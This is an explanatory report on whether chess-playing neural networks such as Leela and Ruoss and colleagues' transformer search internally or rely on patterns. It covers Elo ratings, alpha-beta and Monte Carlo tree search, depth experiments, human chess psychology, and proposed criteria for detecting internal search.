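# Search or Heuristics in Strong Chess Networks: What Would Count as Evidence

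## Chess engines, neural networks and the question at issue

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The standard design combines a search, which plays through possible continuations from the current position, with an evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the reigning world champion in a 1997 match, worked this way, as does Stockfish, which is generally considered the strongest engine available. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which kept this design but took its evaluation from a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source project that rebuilt AlphaZero and then improved on it.

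Search can account for a large part of an engine's strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network that was rated 1,658 when the program played the network's preferred move without searching, and 3,251 when the program ran 100,000 searches before each move.

Some networks nevertheless play very well without running a search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, reported that one such network reached a rating of 2895 against human opponents, which they called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence does not support "grandmaster" and write "master" instead. Either level is far above that of most people who play chess. Engines became strong by working through future moves, so the question is whether a network without a search program has learned to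 do something similar internally or relies on what it can recognise on the current board. Nobody wrote down the procedure that these networks follow, and Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe their internal computation as still largely opaque.

### What the ratings mean

An Elo rating turns game results into a number. In the classic version of the system, the difference between two ratings predicts the score that player A should make against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

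expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to everyone in a group would leave every prediction within it unchanged. The absolute level therefore has to be set some other way, and two groups that seldom play each other can end up on quite different scales. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, give a range of roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest humans, but warn that exact numbers vary between populations.

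The network built by Ruoss and colleagues earned a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, but 2299 against other programs, or bots. The researchers suggest three possible reasons. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and sometimes benefit when the network struggles to finish a won game. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the rating scales for the two groups may have drifted apart. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two ratings could describe much the same strength if drift explains most of the gap, but if bots exploit weaknesses that humans miss, the gap is evidence about how the network plays.

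A network's rating also depends on the speed of the game. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that one Leela network, playing on Lichess without search, had ratings of 2306 at bullet (the fastest games), 2099 at blitz and 2237 at the slower rapid. According to Miłosz and colleagues, no network of this kind has yet played at classical time controls, the slow games in which human grandmasters mostly earn their titles.

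Tournaments between programs avoid some of these problems, but they need an anchor, a program whose rating is fixed in advance to set the scale. Ruoss and colleagues anchored theirs by giving their largest network its Lichess rating against bots, 2299. Monroe and colleagues used the same network and rating to anchor their own tournament, which put a newer Leela network at 2374. Miłosz and colleagues then used that 2374 as their anchor. All of these tournament ratings therefore depend on one program's results against Lichess bots. They are useful for comparing the programs with each other, but they don't translate directly into the ratings of human tournament players.

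### Plies, lines and two example positions

Chess players use the word "move" both for one player's turn and for a pair of turns. A ply is a single turn by one player. Several papers on chess networks use "move" to mean ply. In Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, for example, the "3rd move" is the third ply, which is the second turn of the player who started.

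The principal variation of a position is the line of best play for both sides. A mate in N is a position in which one side can force checkmate on its Nth turn, so a mate in two takes three plies. A tactics puzzle is a position in which one move is clearly better than all the others, usually because of a short forced line. Lichess publishes a large collection of these puzzles, extracted by software from human games, and most research on chess networks uses it.

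This report uses the two positions below as examples throughout. Capital letters are White's pieces and lowercase letters are Black's. K is a king, Q a queen, R a rook, B a bishop, N a knight and P a pawn. White is to move in both positions.

```
     Position A               Position B

8  r . . . . . . k       8  r . . . . . . k
7  p p . . . . p p       7  p p . . . . p p
6  . . . . . . . .       6  . . . . . . . .
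5  . . . . N . . .       5  q . . . N . . .
4  . . B R . . . .       4  . . B R . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .       3  . . . . . . . .
2  . q . . . P P P       2  . . . . . P P P
1  . . . . . . K .       1  . . . . . . K .
   a b c d e f g h          a b c d e f g h
```

In position A, White is behind in material but can force mate in two. The knight moves from e5 to g6, giving check. Black's king cannot move to g8, because the bishop on c4 covers that square, so Black has to take the knight with the h7 pawn. This opens the h-file in front of the king, and the rook gives mate by moving from d4 to h4. The bishop still covers g8, the rook covers h7, a black pawn occupies g7, and no black piece can capture the rook or block its check. In chess notation, the line is Ng6+ hxg6, Rh4 mate, where the plus sign marks a check and the x a capture. Hand analysis found no other win for White. The tempting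 alternative, a knight check on f7, lets the king move to g8, and none of the bishop checks that follow is mate.

Position B is the same except that the black queen stands on a5 instead of b2. The first three plies can go as before, but on the fourth Black can now block the rook's check by moving the queen along the fifth rank from a5 to h5. White's first move opened that path by taking the knight off e5. White can take the queen with the rook and a pawn takes the rook, which leaves White a pawn down with a bishop against a rook, an ending that Black should win.

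The mate in A is familiar. Jenner and colleagues illustrate their paper with a puzzle in which a knight lands on g6, a pawn takes it and a rook mates on h4. Sandmann and colleagues print a version with the colours reversed, in which Black gives up a knight on g3 and mates from h6. A network trained on millions of games will have processed many positions of this type, including some where the sacrifice works and some where it doesn't.

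### How a network gets from a board to a move

Most of the networks under discussion are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Leela's transformers treat the 64 squares of the board as tokens. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square has a list of 768 numbers, which the network updates as it computes. Researchers call these changing lists the residual stream. At the start, the list for e5 in position A records little more than the presence of a white knight.

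The network then updates all 64 lists in a fixed series of 15 steps, called layers. Each layer begins with attention, which carries information between squares through 24 attention heads working in parallel. For each receiving square, a head computes a weight for every square on the board, with the weights adding up to one, and combines information from those squares in proportion to their weights. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head. Monroe and colleagues show an example in which c1, the square of a white rook, takes much of its information from c5, where a black knight is pinned (unable to move without exposing something more valuable behind it). After attention, a small sub-network updates each square's list separately.

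Two output stages, also called heads in a different sense of the word, take the last layer's output as input. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. From each square's final state, it derives two lists of numbers, one for the square as a starting point and one for it as a destination. To score a move, it multiplies the starting list of the square the piece leaves by the destination list of the square it moves to, number by number, and adds the products. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

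Because of this design, the score for Ng6+ in position A depends directly on the final states of only two squares, e5 and g6. Information about h4, the square from which the rook will give mate, can affect that score only if earlier layers have carried it to e5 or g6.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Every pass uses the same amount of computation, whether the position has a single legal move or a difficult combination, whereas a search can run longer when there is time. The network also retains nothing between passes. After Black takes the knight on g6, the program inputs the new board and the network starts again without any plan from the previous turn, so to solve a whole puzzle it has to find the right move afresh each time.

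A program can use either head to choose a move. It can play the policy head's first choice, which takes one forward pass. Or it can run the network on the position after each legal move and pick the move with the best value, which takes one pass per legal move and means that the program itself generates positions one ply ahead. The network of Ruoss and colleagues instead takes a position together with a candidate move and estimates the winning chances after that move, and the program runs it once for each legal move.

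All of this is called searchless play. The term is best read as meaning only that no program outside the network explores a tree of continuations when the move is chosen. It does not specify what happens within the forward pass.

### Search in the training data

Search does come in earlier, during training, when the full Leela engine generates games by playing against itself. For every move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations and visits the promising branches more often. According to Sandmann and colleagues, the policy head then learns to match the share of visits each move received, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined learned this way from searches run by an earlier model.

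Distillation means training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger system. Ruoss and colleagues distilled Stockfish. They had it estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on Lichess, spending at most 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion estimates, equivalent to some 8,864 days of continuous computing. They then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone.

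In both cases the network learns from the results of a search. The training targets record which moves the search favored, or how it evaluated them, but not the lines it examined. The network therefore has to learn its own way of producing similar results.

### Four possible answers

Researchers and commentators have proposed roughly four accounts of what that might be, and position A gives a way to state them.

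The most ambitious explanation is internal search, in which the network works out several future lines, including Ng6+, within its forward pass and picks its move based on how they turn out. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* reports evidence that Leela's network considers more than one line.

A weaker claim is that the network looks ahead along a single line. It would represent the pawn's capture and the rook's arrival on h4 and use this to choose Ng6+, without comparing the line with others. Jenner's 2024 forum post about the look-ahead paper sketches how a network might do this, by examining one promising line and falling back on a safe alternative if that line turned out badly.

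On the third account, the network relies on multi-move patterns. For example, it would have learned that Ng6+ usually works when the king is on h8, a bishop covers g8 and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. A commenter on Jenner's post, p.b., proposed this account with almost the same example, and added that training would also teach the network the exceptions, such as when a black piece can drop back to block the rook.

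The last account is that the network uses simple heuristics and rates Ng6+ highly because of general features of the current board, for example that the move gives check and brings a piece close to the enemy king.

These accounts can be true of the same network in different positions. Jenner and colleagues limit their claim of look-ahead to certain tactical positions, and they expect that Leela, like a human player, can handle many quieter ones without it.

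## Why strong chess players and programs look ahead

### Judging a position from the board alone

The simplest way to evaluate a chess position is to count material. A pawn is conventionally worth 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. In both example positions White has 14 points and Black has 18, so the count from White's side is −4. This doesn't help White decide whether to play Ng6+, which forces mate in A but leads to a losing ending in B.

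A more careful evaluation would also include king safety and how freely the pieces can move, but most of these factors are similar in A and B. To distinguish the positions, the evaluation must reflect that a queen on a5 can reach h5 once the knight has left the fifth rank. A programmer could add a rule for that, but other exceptions would need their own rules. For example, if the queen were on e7, Black would capture the rook when it reached h4.

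Playing the moves out makes such rules unnecessary. After three plies in A, Black is checkmated, so White has won despite being seven points behind. In B the exchanges end after six plies, leaving so few pieces that the position is much easier to judge. Search replaces one difficult judgement about the present position with easier judgements about later ones.

The drawback of looking ahead is the number of later positions. A typical middlegame position has roughly 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion possible sequences of six plies.

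### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

A program that has scored many later positions needs a rule for choosing a move from those scores. The standard rule is minimax, which assumes that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces both minimax and the division of a chess program into search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

In the tree below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are evaluations of the nine resulting positions from White's point of view, so White wants a high number and Black a low one.

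```
White to move
 |-- move a -- positions after Black's replies:   3   5   4
 |-- move b -- positions after Black's replies:   1   8   9
 |-- move c -- positions after Black's replies:   6   2   7
```

The program works backward from the end of the tree. After move a, Black would choose the reply that leads to 3, so move a is worth 3. By the same reasoning, move b is worth 1 and move c is worth 2, so White plays a and expects to get 3. The largest number in the tree is the 9 under move b, but White can't count on it because Black has a better reply. In a deeper tree the program does the same, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is.

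Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer while evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the program examines the tree from top to bottom and from left to right. It looks at all three replies to move a and finds that the move guarantees White 3. The first reply to move b gives 1. Black could choose that reply, so b is worth at most 1, and the program skips the positions worth 8 and 9. The first reply to move c gives 6, so c could still be better than a. The second gives 2, so c is worth at most 2, which is less than a, and the program skips the 7. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine.

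The method is named after two running bounds. Alpha is the score that White can secure with the moves examined so far, here 3, and beta is the equivalent for Black. The program uses beta in deeper trees, where it stops examining White's options in a position once it finds one so good that Black would have avoided the position earlier.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the 2 had come first under move c, the program would have skipped two positions there instead of one. With b moves in every position, a search of d plies and perfect ordering, the number of final positions that alpha-beta must evaluate is

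b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1 (for even d)

For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For 35 moves and six plies it gives 85,749 instead of 1.8 billion. Real programs fall between the two. They get closer to the lower figure by first trying the moves they guess are good, such as captures. So even a program that relies on search uses heuristics heavily, both to decide which moves to examine first and to score the positions it reaches.

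### Quiet positions and the horizon effect

A search has to stop somewhere, and a material count can be badly wrong if it stops in the middle of an exchange. The line in position B shows how much the stopping point matters:

| Plies played | Last move | Material count for White |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | −4 |
| 1 | Ng6+ | −4 |
| 2 | hxg6 | −7 |
| 3 | Rh4+ | −7 |
| 4 | Qh5 | −7 |
| 5 | Rxh5+ | +2 |
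| 6 | gxh5 | −3 |

A program that searched exactly five plies would evaluate the sacrifice as winning a queen for a knight. But on the sixth ply White also loses the rook, and is still behind in material with too little left to attack with.

The usual remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its depth limit, it keeps searching, but considers only captures, and in some programs checks, until the position is quiet. At each step the side to move may also stop and accept the current evaluation, unless it is in check. In position B, this extends the five-ply search to the pawn's capture on h5 and corrects the count from +2 to −3. The extension takes little computation because it ignores most legal moves.

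Quiescence search doesn't help when the loss depends on a quiet move. Suppose a program searches four plies and one of its bishops is nearly trapped. The opponent needs one quiet move to close the last escape square and can then take the bishop on the fourth ply, which the search reaches. But suppose the program can first push a pawn that attacks the opponent's queen. The opponent takes the pawn on the second ply, closes the escape square on the fourth and takes the bishop on the sixth, beyond the search limit. The quiescence search misses this too, because after the fourth ply it is the program's turn and there are no captures to examine. The search therefore counts the loss of a pawn instead of a bishop. The program gives up the pawn, and on its next turn the bishop is in the same danger.

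A program with a fixed search depth can choose moves that only delay a loss, because the delay pushes the loss past the depth it searches. This is called the horizon effect. Searching deeper moves the horizon further away but doesn't remove it. Programs therefore search some lines deeper than others, for example by adding a ply after each check.

### Monte Carlo tree search

According to Plaat, game programmers from the 1950s onwards learned to try every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. AlphaZero and Leela instead use Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately leaves moves out. This method arrived in 2006 and first succeeded in Go. Its original versions scored positions by sampling, whereas AlphaZero and Leela use a neural network.

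The search builds its tree one position at a time, and each addition begins at the current position. To choose which move to follow, the program calculates a score for every legal move:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the search's earlier visits to the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy head gives the move. N is the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this move. c sets the balance between the two terms, and in AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on. The first term favors moves with good results so far. The second favors moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as n grows.

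Here is one step in position A, with invented figures. For brevity, assume that only three moves matter, the search has made 100 visits and c is 1.5.

| Move | P | n | Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nf7+ | 0.50 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Rd1 | 0.30 | 21 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ng6+ | 0.20 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For Ng6+ the second term is 1.5 × 0.20 × 10 / 10 = 0.30. The knight check on f7 has a better average so far, but Ng6+ has the highest score, so the program follows it. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight. The program then applies the formula to White's moves in the new position. Suppose it picks Rh4, which the search has not tried before.

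The program now adds the position after Rh4 to the tree. Normally it would then get move probabilities and a value from the network, but Rh4 is checkmate, so it uses the actual result, +1 for White. It passes this value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the averages, with the sign reversed on Black's turns. Ng6+ now has 10 visits, and its average rises from 0.05 to (9 × 0.05 + 1) / 10 = 0.145, which makes the program more likely to choose it again. If later visits keep confirming the mate, Ng6+ overtakes Nf7+ after about sixty more.

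When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. An average is less exact than a minimax value because it includes results from poor replies. But as the search continues, visits concentrate on the better replies, and the average tends to converge with the minimax value. Relying on the policy head is risky, however. If P for Ng6+ had been 0.002 instead of 0.20, the second term would have been only 0.03 even before the first visit, and the search might not have tried the move for a long time.

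### How much strength comes from depth

The most direct way to measure the value of search is to have a program play a copy of itself that looks further ahead. Ken Thompson did this first, with Belle, a chess machine from Bell Labs. Belle initially searched four plies and reached eight by 1978, and in 1983 it became the first computer to earn the title of master, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*.

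*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) summarises Thompson's experiments and those that followed. In 1982 Thompson took versions of Belle that searched between three and eight plies and played 20 games between each pair that differed by one ply. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average. In a second experiment, published in 1983, Thompson and Joe Condon had versions searching four to nine plies all play each other. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with a slight hint that it was shrinking from six plies upwards. Experiments with other programs found gains of about 228 points per ply for Phoenix and about 200 for The Turk.

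These differences are enormous but very uncertain. By Heinz's formula, a 15–5 result in a 20-game match is compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from about 40 to 480 points. Heinz concluded that none of the earlier experiments had included enough games to measure the gains reliably, let alone show whether they shrink, and estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

Heinz then ran a larger experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. In seven matches totaling 14,650 games, one copy of the program searched a ply deeper than the other. The copies otherwise had the same settings and memory, and they played each opening twice, switching colors.

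| Depths (plies) | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | +159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | +169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | +137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | +118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | +112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | +101 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | +84 |

Heinz could say with 95% confidence that an extra ply helped less at the deeper end than at the shallow end, though not exactly how fast the gains fell. The twelfth ply still added 84 points. As depth increased, the deeper version kept losing around 11% of its games, but it drew more and won fewer. This would be expected if the shallower version was making fewer losing mistakes. Part of the decline would then come from the game itself, because extra depth can't beat an opponent that makes no losing mistakes.

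Other evidence suggests that deep search keeps changing a program's choice of move. Heinz cites an experiment by Hyatt and Newborn, who had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply onwards, each further ply changed the preferred move in about 15% to 17% of the positions. Heinz's own program, DarkThought, behaved similarly up to 16 plies.

The depths for Fritz are nominal, because the program extended some lines and cut others short as it normally would. The rating differences also come from games between copies of one program and may not hold against other opponents, a question Heinz describes as unresolved.

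Some studies measured time or speed instead of depth. They found that each doubling gained 156 points for the program TechMate and 109 for Zugzwang. The Leela-style program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gained 1,593 points from 100,000 searches per move, an average of roughly 96 per doubling. The scales differ, so the similarity to Zugzwang may be a coincidence, but search has clearly remained valuable for programs whose evaluation is far better than any in the 1980s.

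### Programs with more knowledge and less search

If search makes up for weak judgement, a program with better judgement should need less search. Hans Berliner's team tested something close to this in 1990 with their chess machine Hitech and Lotech, a version with much of its chess knowledge removed. According to Heinz's summary, they played 1,056 games between versions searching four to nine plies. An extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. The smaller gain for Hitech fits the idea that knowledge and search partly substitute for each other, but each match had only 16 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

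Both of these machines still searched. A few researchers tried to base programs more directly on pattern recognition. One such program was CHUMP, which the Chess Programming Wiki's page on Fernand Gobet describes as a pattern-learning chess program based on a model of human memory. Programs like this were mainly of interest as psychology, and they had limited success even there. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs et al., 2023) says that building models that accurately predict individual chess players' moves has proved difficult. The strong searchless networks are the first programs based on pattern recognition to seriously compete with search.

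### Recognition and calculation in human players

Human players examine far fewer positions than programs, so psychologists have long asked how much of their skill comes from calculating ahead and how much from recognising what matters on the board. Adriaan de Groot published the classic study in 1946. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) summarises its main finding, that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts but concentrated on the promising ones much sooner. De Groot judged that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Skilled players could also reproduce a position almost perfectly after a brief look.

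In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that chess experts remember a large number of familiar groups of pieces, called chunks, which bring plausible moves to mind. Dennis Holding argued instead that chess skill rests on search, evaluation and general knowledge.

One way to test these views is to reduce players' thinking time. This should weaken their play badly if strength depends mostly on calculation, but much less if it depends mostly on recognition, which is fast. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, used the results of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in simultaneous matches against national teams of four to eight players. Kasparov divided his time between all the boards, yet performed only slightly below his normal tournament level. Gobet and Simon took this as evidence that recognition is the more important process. Gobet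 later added four more matches and reported a median performance rating of 2682, when Kasparov's tournament rating was roughly 2700 to 2800.

That inference has a weak point, because Kasparov still had a little time per move and could spend it on the positions that most needed calculation. The results show that a world champion can play very well with much less look-ahead than usual, but not how well Kasparov would have played with none.

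Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst approached the question through mistakes. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, had a strong chess program look for blunders in hundreds of games by the same 23 grandmasters, played under three sets of conditions. A blunder was generally a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's first choice. Gobet's reply gives the results:

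| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid blindfold (players can't see the board) | under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

The difference between classical and rapid games was statistically significant, but the difference between rapid and blindfold games wasn't. Chabris and Hearst concluded that extra time to think ahead substantially improves grandmasters' play, and that both recognition and calculation matter. They doubted that the argument over which matters more could be resolved.

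Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36.5% more blunders, which seems a small increase if calculation is the key to their skill. Gobet also pointed out that computer-detected blunders are a crude measure, because strong players often lose through an accumulation of small errors, and questioned the statistical test, which treated moves from the same game as independent.

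The data do not establish either reading. Gobet acknowledges that it is impossible to tell whether a 36.5% increase is large without information such as how often weaker players blunder or how many blunders each theory predicts. The theories are also more similar than the argument implies. Chase and Simon's account includes look-ahead, with recognition operating again at each imagined position to suggest the next move to consider, much as the policy head guides Leela's search.

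Van Opheusden and colleagues tried to measure planning depth itself in a simpler game, where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. They built a model of a human player that scores positions by counting features (such as three pieces in a row), searches the most promising continuations first, drops the unpromising ones and sometimes overlooks a feature. They fitted this model to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted model's search tree. The model also predicted, moderately well, how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at, which makes it more credible that they were doing something like a search.

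In the main experiment, 30 people played for five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at judging how much each feature is worth (their feature weights). Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also rose with practice, but the feature weights improved too, from a lower starting point.

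In a further experiment, 30 players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Those with more time planned more deeply, as expected if the measure is sound, but they did not play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper planning. Looking further ahead apparently does not guarantee stronger play if players judge the positions at the end of the line carelessly.

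The finding that planning deepens with skill can be reconciled with de Groot's results, because he compared the best players in the world with people who were already experts. Van Opheusden and colleagues mostly followed relative beginners, in a game with far fewer patterns to learn, and they suspect that knowledge of features would account for more of an expert's advantage in chess. Gobet's computer model of chess thinking, SEARCH, also predicts that stronger players look further ahead on average, because recognised patterns supply moves automatically and so make deeper search easier. Van Opheusden and colleagues reach a similar explanation from a memory test, in which better players were especially good at reconstructing the features that their model uses to evaluate positions. Players who take in those features faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, which may be one reason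 they look further ahead.

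## Search, look-ahead, patterns and stored results: what each requires

The four-in-a-row study could measure how far ahead people plan because its model assumed that people search. Nobody can assume that a chess network searches, so it helps to define in advance what would count as search and what would only resemble it.

### Six criteria for internal search

A similar problem came up with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the game. Definitions of planning usually assume such a model, so the paper uses three conditions instead: the network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence.

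The researchers looked for evidence of each condition separately. Probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's internal state, predicted the direction in which the network would later push each box far better than probes given only the board. On some levels, the network first planned a route that looked good but was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers changed the internal plan, the network's actions changed too.

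Chess calls for a finer division, because there is an opponent and because learned patterns can imitate some of these conditions. A network that searches internally should meet six criteria:

1. Representation: its internal state contains information about future positions or moves, such as the rook's arrival on h4 in position A.
2. Derivation: it works this information out from the present position, by a process that behaves like the rules of chess.
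3. Evaluation: it assesses how good the future positions are.
4. Return: the assessments travel back to the move under consideration. In Leela, this would mean that information from h4 reaches g6 or e5.
5. Comparison: it does this for several lines, including different replies by the opponent, and ranks its own moves by how the lines turn out.
6. Effect: the result changes which move it plays.

Representation on its own is weak evidence. Hanna and Ameisen make this point about language models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning. Similarly, a probe might predict Rh4 from position A simply because knight sacrifices on g6 tend to lead to rook checks on the h-file.

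Hanna and Ameisen therefore require the representation of a future word to have two causal effects. It must lead the model to write that word later, and it must shape the text in between so that the word fits. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the internal features for the planned word, Qwen-3 models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct.

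Only the second of these effects can occur in a network like Leela's. The network starts afresh after every move, so whatever it represents about Rh4 while choosing Ng6+ can only help to cause Ng6+, not the choice of Rh4 on the next turn.

Bush and colleagues accept any method of predicting consequences, so derivation does not require a miniature chessboard inside the network. The process could also run backwards. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan two ways a future move might enter into the network's decision, which the experiments on Leela can't tell apart. The network might start from candidate moves and look for good follow-ups to each, or it might start from a desirable checkmate and work back to a move that prepares it. In position A, working back would start from the rook on h4, which would give mate if the h7 pawn were gone, and lead to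 Ng6+, which draws the pawn away.

In either case, the line the network represents should change with the position as the rules of chess require. If the black queen is placed on a5 instead of b2, the network should represent the block on h5. It can't find that block among the queen's current legal moves, because the white knight on e5 still stands between a5 and h5.

Every policy head compares moves in the trivial sense that it scores them all, so the comparison criterion has to require more. For internal search, the scores must depend on how the lines turn out, and a good reply by the opponent must count against a line. Positions A and B can't test the requirement about replies, because every black move in the main lines is the only legal one. Jenner told Filan that the look-ahead experiments also relied on puzzles where the opponent had one clear response.

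The team briefly tried a few positions in which two first moves led to mate. When they interfered with one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. The evaluation changed only when they interfered with both. This is consistent with the network taking the better of two lines, but the team never tested it systematically.

*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* took a related approach with pairs of roughly equal lines, and found that disturbing a later move in one line often made the network favor the other. This result is hard to interpret because move probabilities add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the total for the rest, whether or not the network compares the lines.

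A network can also work out a line and then play something else. Sandmann and colleagues report positions in which Leela's look-ahead appears to operate normally, but learned preferences override it in the final output. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead always goes on in Leela but often makes no difference because heuristics already give the right move. Similarly, Hanna and Ameisen found that switching off the planned word had almost no effect when the correct article was the more common "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

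A chess network may therefore use different methods in different positions. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the small language model Gemma-2-2B switches between planning and improvising within a single task. It also gives examples that its criteria could not classify as either.

### What look-ahead can do without

Look-ahead requires less than search. Jenner told Filan that his working definition was that the network represents moves it is likely to make in the near future and uses them to decide its current move. This definition covers representation and effect. It also implies some form of return, since information about the later move has to reach the present decision, but that information doesn't have to be a score.

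Look-ahead does not require evaluating future positions, or comparing lines, since it can follow just one. For example, a network might predict that it will soon play Rh4 and prepare for that move without assessing the resulting position.

Jenner's definition of look-ahead doesn't mention derivation, but without that requirement, a network that had merely learned to associate a certain arrangement of pieces with Ng6+ and a later rook move to h4 would qualify. To distinguish look-ahead from multi-move patterns, we have to require that the network works the line out, but this is the hardest criterion to check. Even after following Leela's representations as far as the seventh ply, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* acknowledges that it can't definitively tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

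### Five hard cases

The criteria are easier to judge on systems whose workings are known. The table applies them to four such systems, counting only what happens when each system chooses a move.

| System | Representation | Derivation | Evaluation | Return | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of best moves | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| One-ply scorer | one ply | yes | yes | yes | own moves only | yes |
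| Minimax circuit | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Smothered-mate pattern | possibly | no | no | possibly | no | possibly |

An endgame tablebase lists the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. Programmers build one before the game begins by searching backward from checkmate. They first mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move. They then mark a position as won if the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

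If the table also stores the best move for each position, a program can play perfectly without meeting any of the criteria. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that a model that learns the right output for each input independently, as a table does, cannot itself search.

The largest complete tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, and positions A and B each have fourteen. A hypothetical fourteen-piece table would give the correct result for both, but the two entries would be independent, so deleting the entry for A would leave the program without an answer in A and would not affect its play in B.

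Many tablebases store only results, so a program using one has to try each legal move and look up the resulting position. This makes it a one-ply scorer, meaning that it evaluates the position after each of its own moves and plays the move that scores best. It uses the rules to generate future positions and compares them, but it doesn't examine the opponent's replies, so it isn't searching in the full sense.

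How well a one-ply scorer plays depends entirely on its evaluation. White has no capture on the first move in either example position, so a scorer that counts material gives every move −4 and can't choose between them. The network of Ruoss and colleagues, which estimates the winning chances after each move, could do much better. To do so, its estimate for Ng6+ would have to reflect everything that follows the sacrifice, and we still wouldn't know how the network arrives at that estimate.

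The next case is a minimax search built into a fixed circuit. With 35 legal moves in every position, three plies lead to 42,875 final positions. A large enough circuit could contain a separate evaluator for each of them, followed by layers that take the maximum or minimum at each ply. Like a forward pass, it would have no loops or memory and perform the same amount of computation on every position. It would still meet all six criteria, so a single forward pass doesn't rule out search.

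Hubinger and colleagues describe TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to run a tree search over its own internal representations of future states. They suggest that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure by itself.

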